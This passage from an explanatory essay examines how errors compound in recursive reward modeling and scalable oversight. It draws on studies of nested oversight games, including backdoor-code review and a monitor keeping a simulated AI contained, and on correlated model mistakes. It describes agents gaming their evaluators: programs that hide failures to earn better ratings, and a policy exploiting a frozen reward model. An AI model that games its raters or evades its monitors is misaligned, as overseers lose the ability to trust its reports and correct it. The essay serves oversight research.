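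A developer can bridge a large capability gap in one step or in several smaller ones. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but every added step is another chance to fail. The following table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming each point of general capability adds one point to both ratings.

| Number of steps | Success if neither side has an advantage at equal capability | Success if the overseer has an 800-point advantage at equal capability |
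|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 88.2% |

If the overseer has no advantage, it has less than a 50% chance of success at each step, so adding steps lowers its overall chance. With a large advantage, two steps are better than one, but ten are worse. Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of steps approaches the capability gap times ln 10 / 400 as the overseer's advantage becomes very large. This is about 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 11.5 for a gap of 2,000.

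They applied this to four games. In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for hidden behavior in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI system contained. In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from extra capability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger ones.

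Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success at a gap of 400 points was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. It was 51.7% for Debate, but a judge choosing at random would pick the right side half the time. The estimates are lower for larger gaps.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors compound or fade. The opponents were also ordinary models playing a role, and the games were fairly simple.

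Their figures are for a chain of overseers, each of which has to win a contest against a stronger model that already exists. If the overseer wins, the calculation treats the stronger model as fully trustworthy, so the overseer's smaller mistakes have no further effect. In recursive reward modeling, an assistant helps train the next agent and so influences what it learns. That agent may turn out mostly reliable but with a few bad habits, which then affect the help it gives at the next level.

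A single mistake also has different effects in the two kinds of chain. One missed attack can defeat an overseer, whereas one wrong rating does little damage in training because thousands of others can outweigh it. But a flaw that the assistant *always* misses will shape the next agent. The success rates from the four games therefore do not estimate the chance that recursive reward modeling works. They may be too low, because the opponents were trying to win and no person took part, or too high, because each success counts as complete.

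### When errors carry over

The second illustration allows for partial errors. Let error(*k*) be the share of A(k)'s work that is wrong without the assisted user noticing, and suppose that

error(*k*) = *a* × error(*k* − 1) + *b*.

Here *b* is the error a level would have even with a perfect assistant, for instance because the reward model had too few ratings to learn from. The error amplification, *a*, is the factor by which a mistake at one level changes the size of the mistake at the next. The table assumes that *b* is 2% and that the user makes no mistakes when judging A1 unaided.

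| *a* | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | In a long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.75% | Settles at 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% | Settles at 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | Grows by 2 points per level |
| 1.5 | 2% | 5% | 9.5% | 16.25% | Grows faster at each level |

If *a* is below 1, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). This is also the limit *E* that the induction needs. If A(k−1)'s error is at most *b*/(1 − *a*), then A(k)'s error is at most

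*a* × *b*/(1 − *a*) + *b* = *b*/(1 − *a*),

so the limit passes from each level to the next. If *a* is 1 or more, no such limit exists unless *b* is zero.

The induction therefore depends mainly on whether *a* is below 1. Even that may not be enough, since an agent that is wrong 20% of the time could be useless for many purposes. In a short chain, the error can stay small even if *a* is above 1. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.1%, for example, the error at the fourth level is only 0.8%. Over the three to five levels that Leike thought experts could break down by hand, keeping new errors rare may matter as much as keeping old ones from growing.

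In a real chain, *a* would probably vary with the kind of mistake, how hard developers train each agent, and how much of the evaluation the user can still check.

### What makes errors grow

Training can greatly increase the effect of a small mistake, because reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a high rating. Suppose an assistant that reviews programs never objects when a program hits an error and silently continues. Before training, 2% of the agent's programs hide a failure this way. On tasks that are too hard for the agent, hiding the failure earns a better rating than reporting it, so after training, 20% of its programs might hide one. The assistant is no worse at reviewing than before, but it now misses failures in ten times as many programs.

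This happened in the Atari experiments with a frozen reward model, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score fell. The reward model's average accuracy on earlier behavior was a poor predictor of this failure, because the new agent's behavior moved toward the cases that the reward model scored wrongly. Similarly, an assistant that is right 98% of the time on a fixed test could be wrong far more often on the work of an agent trained on its judgments.

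Random mistakes are much less dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes this precise for a related problem, in which several weaker overseers score an AI agent's proposed actions. The method gives the overseers' concerns more weight after each harmful outcome and less after each harmless one. In the long run, this keeps the rate of harm at or below a target the user sets.

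Overman and Bayati then ask what happens if the reports of harm contain errors. If the errors are random and average out to zero, they can raise the bound on the rate of harm by

*σ* × √(2 ln(1/*δ*) / *n*),

where *σ* is the typical size of an error, *n* is the number of reports, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With *σ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 5%, this is about 2.4 percentage points after 100 reports and 0.24 after 10,000. But if errors of up to 0.1 can all point in the same direction, they can add up to 10 percentage points, and further reports don't reduce this.

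The method adjusts an agent's caution during use and doesn't train a reward model, but the distinction between random and consistent mistakes also applies to ratings. More data cancels out the random mistakes but not the consistent ones.

The amplification may also increase at higher levels. A user who judges A2 can still check much of A1's help directly. By A6, the user relies on assistants for most of the evaluation, so the user will catch fewer inherited mistakes using their own knowledge.

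### What makes errors shrink

Leike and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce mistakes. The first is an ensemble, in which several agents do the same job separately. A majority vote among them corrects mistakes that only a few of the agents make, but not mistakes that most of them share.

Evidence from AI judges is mixed. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of research in which language models evaluate other models' judgments, describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2025) with groups of AI judges. Larger and more varied groups were less affected by the order in which they saw two answers, a common bias. But adding a judge without this bias helped little unless the model combining the verdicts could recognize that judge and give it more weight.

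The second suggestion is to train agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. In the formula above, an agent that catches a share *c* of the inherited mistakes lowers the amplification from *a* to *a*(1 − *c*). If *a* is 1.5, the agent has to catch more than a third of the inherited mistakes to bring the amplification below 1. If it catches half, the amplification falls to 0.75 and, with *b* = 2%, the error settles at 8%. The agent also has to keep learning, or it will fall behind as the frozen critic did in the programming experiment by Wu, Zhang and colleagues.

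New human ratings can also help, because they let the user correct a reward model that the agent has learned to exploit. Leike and colleagues would like the agent to share responsibility for deciding when it needs feedback, for example by asking when it is uncertain. Otherwise, timely feedback might cost too much.

These ratings correct the reward model's mistakes in predicting the user's judgment, but not mistakes in the judgment itself. A user who relies on the same assistant will overlook the same flaw next week, and if the reward model has learned the mistake with high confidence, its uncertainty estimates won't reveal it. To stop the error from passing to the next level, the new judgment has to come from a different source. An expert might spend a week on a chip report that normally gets an hour, or the user might consult an assistant with a different training history. Even a small sample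 of such checks could reveal that a type of flaw has become more common from one level to the next.

Real-world outcomes are even more independent. Whether a chip overheats doesn't depend on what the assistants wrote about it. Developers could use such outcomes to correct ratings and to improve how an evaluation is divided into smaller tasks.

Outcomes usually arrive late, but Overman and Bayati show that delay can do less lasting damage than bias. In their setting, if every report of harm arrives at most *D* rounds late, the delay adds at most *D*/*n* to the bound on the rate of harm after *n* rounds. A delay of 50 rounds adds at most 5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and half a point after 10,000. This only helps if the outcome eventually arrives and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, developers can't use it to correct an agent they want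 to release this year.

### When the levels share their mistakes

Ensembles and searches for mistakes only work if the checking agent doesn't share the blind spots of the agent that made the mistake. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, and even separately trained models often learn from similar text and human ratings.

One way to measure shared mistakes is to count how often two models are both right or both wrong, then compare this with what chance would produce. If *o* is the observed share and *e* is the share expected by chance, their error consistency is

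(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *e* is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5%. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, instead of 10%. If one model checks the other, it can therefore catch at most 45% of the other's mistakes, instead of 90%.

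Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two wrong answers as agreement only if the models chose the same wrong option, and it also accounts for the probability each model gave to every option. They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by chance.

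Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If it continues, choosing an assistant from a different company will provide less protection as models improve. However, the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and models that share mistakes on multiple-choice questions may not do so on long reports or programs.

Models also tend to judge similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide whether free-form answers from other models were correct, without giving them the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model of the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their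 own. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues point out that testing whether similarity causes the higher scores would require a way to make models less similar without making them less capable.

In recursive reward modeling, errors would grow more from level to level if an assistant approved mistakes because it would have made them too. The agent being trained would earn good ratings for those mistakes, and after training it would serve as the next assistant.

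Shared mistakes can make the whole chain more likely to work. If the 22 levels in the first illustration always succeeded or failed together, the chain would work 95% of the time instead of 32%. But in the other 5% of cases, every level would have the same fault, and no level could reveal it to the user.

Meta-Rewarding, a method that Silva and colleagues review, may be the closest test of a chain with shared parameters. A single model answers questions, judges its answers, judges those judgments, and trains on the results over several rounds. Its win rate on one test of answer quality rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, so the extra level didn't stop the model from improving. But in later rounds, both its win rate and its agreement with human judgments improved more slowly. By the third round, the model still favored answers in certain positions. It also tended to give too many high scores, which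 made good and mediocre answers harder to tell apart, and it improved little at judging answers it hadn't written.

Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking layers of AI judges has limited value, because models share biases and judging a judgment mostly tests whether it is consistent, not whether it is true. They consider human judgment essential, especially for subtle questions or questions of value. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn that recursive evaluation by language models can add uncertainty when it is not anchored to human judgment or to success on the task.

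Both warnings are about AI systems that judge each other without human help. Recursive reward modeling keeps a user at every level, who can check the AI systems as long as they can still notice that something is wrong. If the user always accepted a misleading assistant's verdict, the process would be little better than AI systems judging each other alone.

### Several overseers at one level

Some assistants in a chain work side by side, such as those that report on different properties of a chip. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on how much the errors in such parallel reports can add up.

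In their method, each overseer gives one score to the action that the agent proposes and another to a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty for the action is the sum of the differences between these two scores over all overseers. Suppose that overseer *i*'s scores are never wrong by more than *σᵢ*. The penalty is then wrong by at most

2 × (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σₙ*).

The factor of 2 is there because an overseer can misjudge both the action and the default, in opposite directions. With ten overseers that are each wrong by at most 0.05, the penalty is wrong by at most 1. If error-free overseers would give every harmful action a penalty of at least 3, the real ones will give it at least 2. The method then has to weight the penalty up to 50% more heavily to guarantee that the agent never chooses a harmful action, which also makes the agent reject more harmless ones. If the error-free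 penalty could be as low as 1, the guarantee would no longer hold.

The bound holds even if all the overseers make the same mistake, so it doesn't need the independence that ensembles rely on. However, it requires a limit on each overseer's worst error. An overseer with a complete blind spot might give a dangerous action the same score as the safe default, and its *σᵢ* would have to be large enough to cover that error.

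The result suggests that in recursive reward modeling, errors within a level add up predictably if a fixed formula combines the reports, but it doesn't limit how errors grow between levels. Parallel overseers don't train one another, so no overseer's mistake passes through another agent's training, and nothing in the bound corresponds to *a*.

### How to measure error amplification

Developers could estimate *a* by deliberately varying the quality of an assistant and observing what happens to the next agent:

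1. They choose a task whose correct answers the experimenters know but the users can't work out alone.
2. They train several versions of A1 that differ only in how often they make mistakes, for example in 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of their reports.
3. Users rate A2's work with the help of one version, and a separate copy of A2 trains on each set of ratings.
4. The experimenters compare every copy of A2 with the correct answers.

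The slope of A2's error against A1's error is *a*, and the error of the copy trained with the most reliable A1 is *b*. If A2 is wrong 3% of the time with a perfect A1 and 8% of the time with an A1 that errs in 10% of its reports, then *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3%. The experimenters would have to repeat the measurement for at least one more level, because *a* may change. They should also compare random mistakes with a consistent blind spot, and measure how much each method of damping lowers the slope.

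OpenAI's book summarizer and DeepSeekMath-V2 had some of the levels that such an experiment needs, but their main results describe how well the finished systems worked. Errors built up in the book summaries as one trained model summarized its own summaries, whereas *a* concerns errors that pass from one agent into the *training* of another.

Goel and colleagues come closer, at least for a single step, with their weak-to-strong experiments. They trained larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on answers from smaller models (1 to 3 billion) that had already specialized in the task. Averaged over 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, the small supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, while the larger students were right 75.1% of the time before this training and 82.5% afterward.

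The students therefore made fewer errors than their supervisors, 17.5% compared with 20.8%. If the formula above applied, *a* would be at most 0.84, because *b* can't be negative. Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the student could answer after training on correct answers. Students trained on the supervisor's answers instead still got 71.9% of these questions right. The students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, which fits the idea that shared mistakes raise the amplification.

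This is encouraging evidence that a trained model doesn't have to inherit all of its teacher's errors. But the students only learned to imitate answers, and imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, doesn't reward a model for finding outputs that its evaluator wrongly approves. To measure *a* for recursive reward modeling, experimenters would have to train A2 by reinforcement learning for long enough to see whether its ratings keep rising after its real accuracy stops improving.
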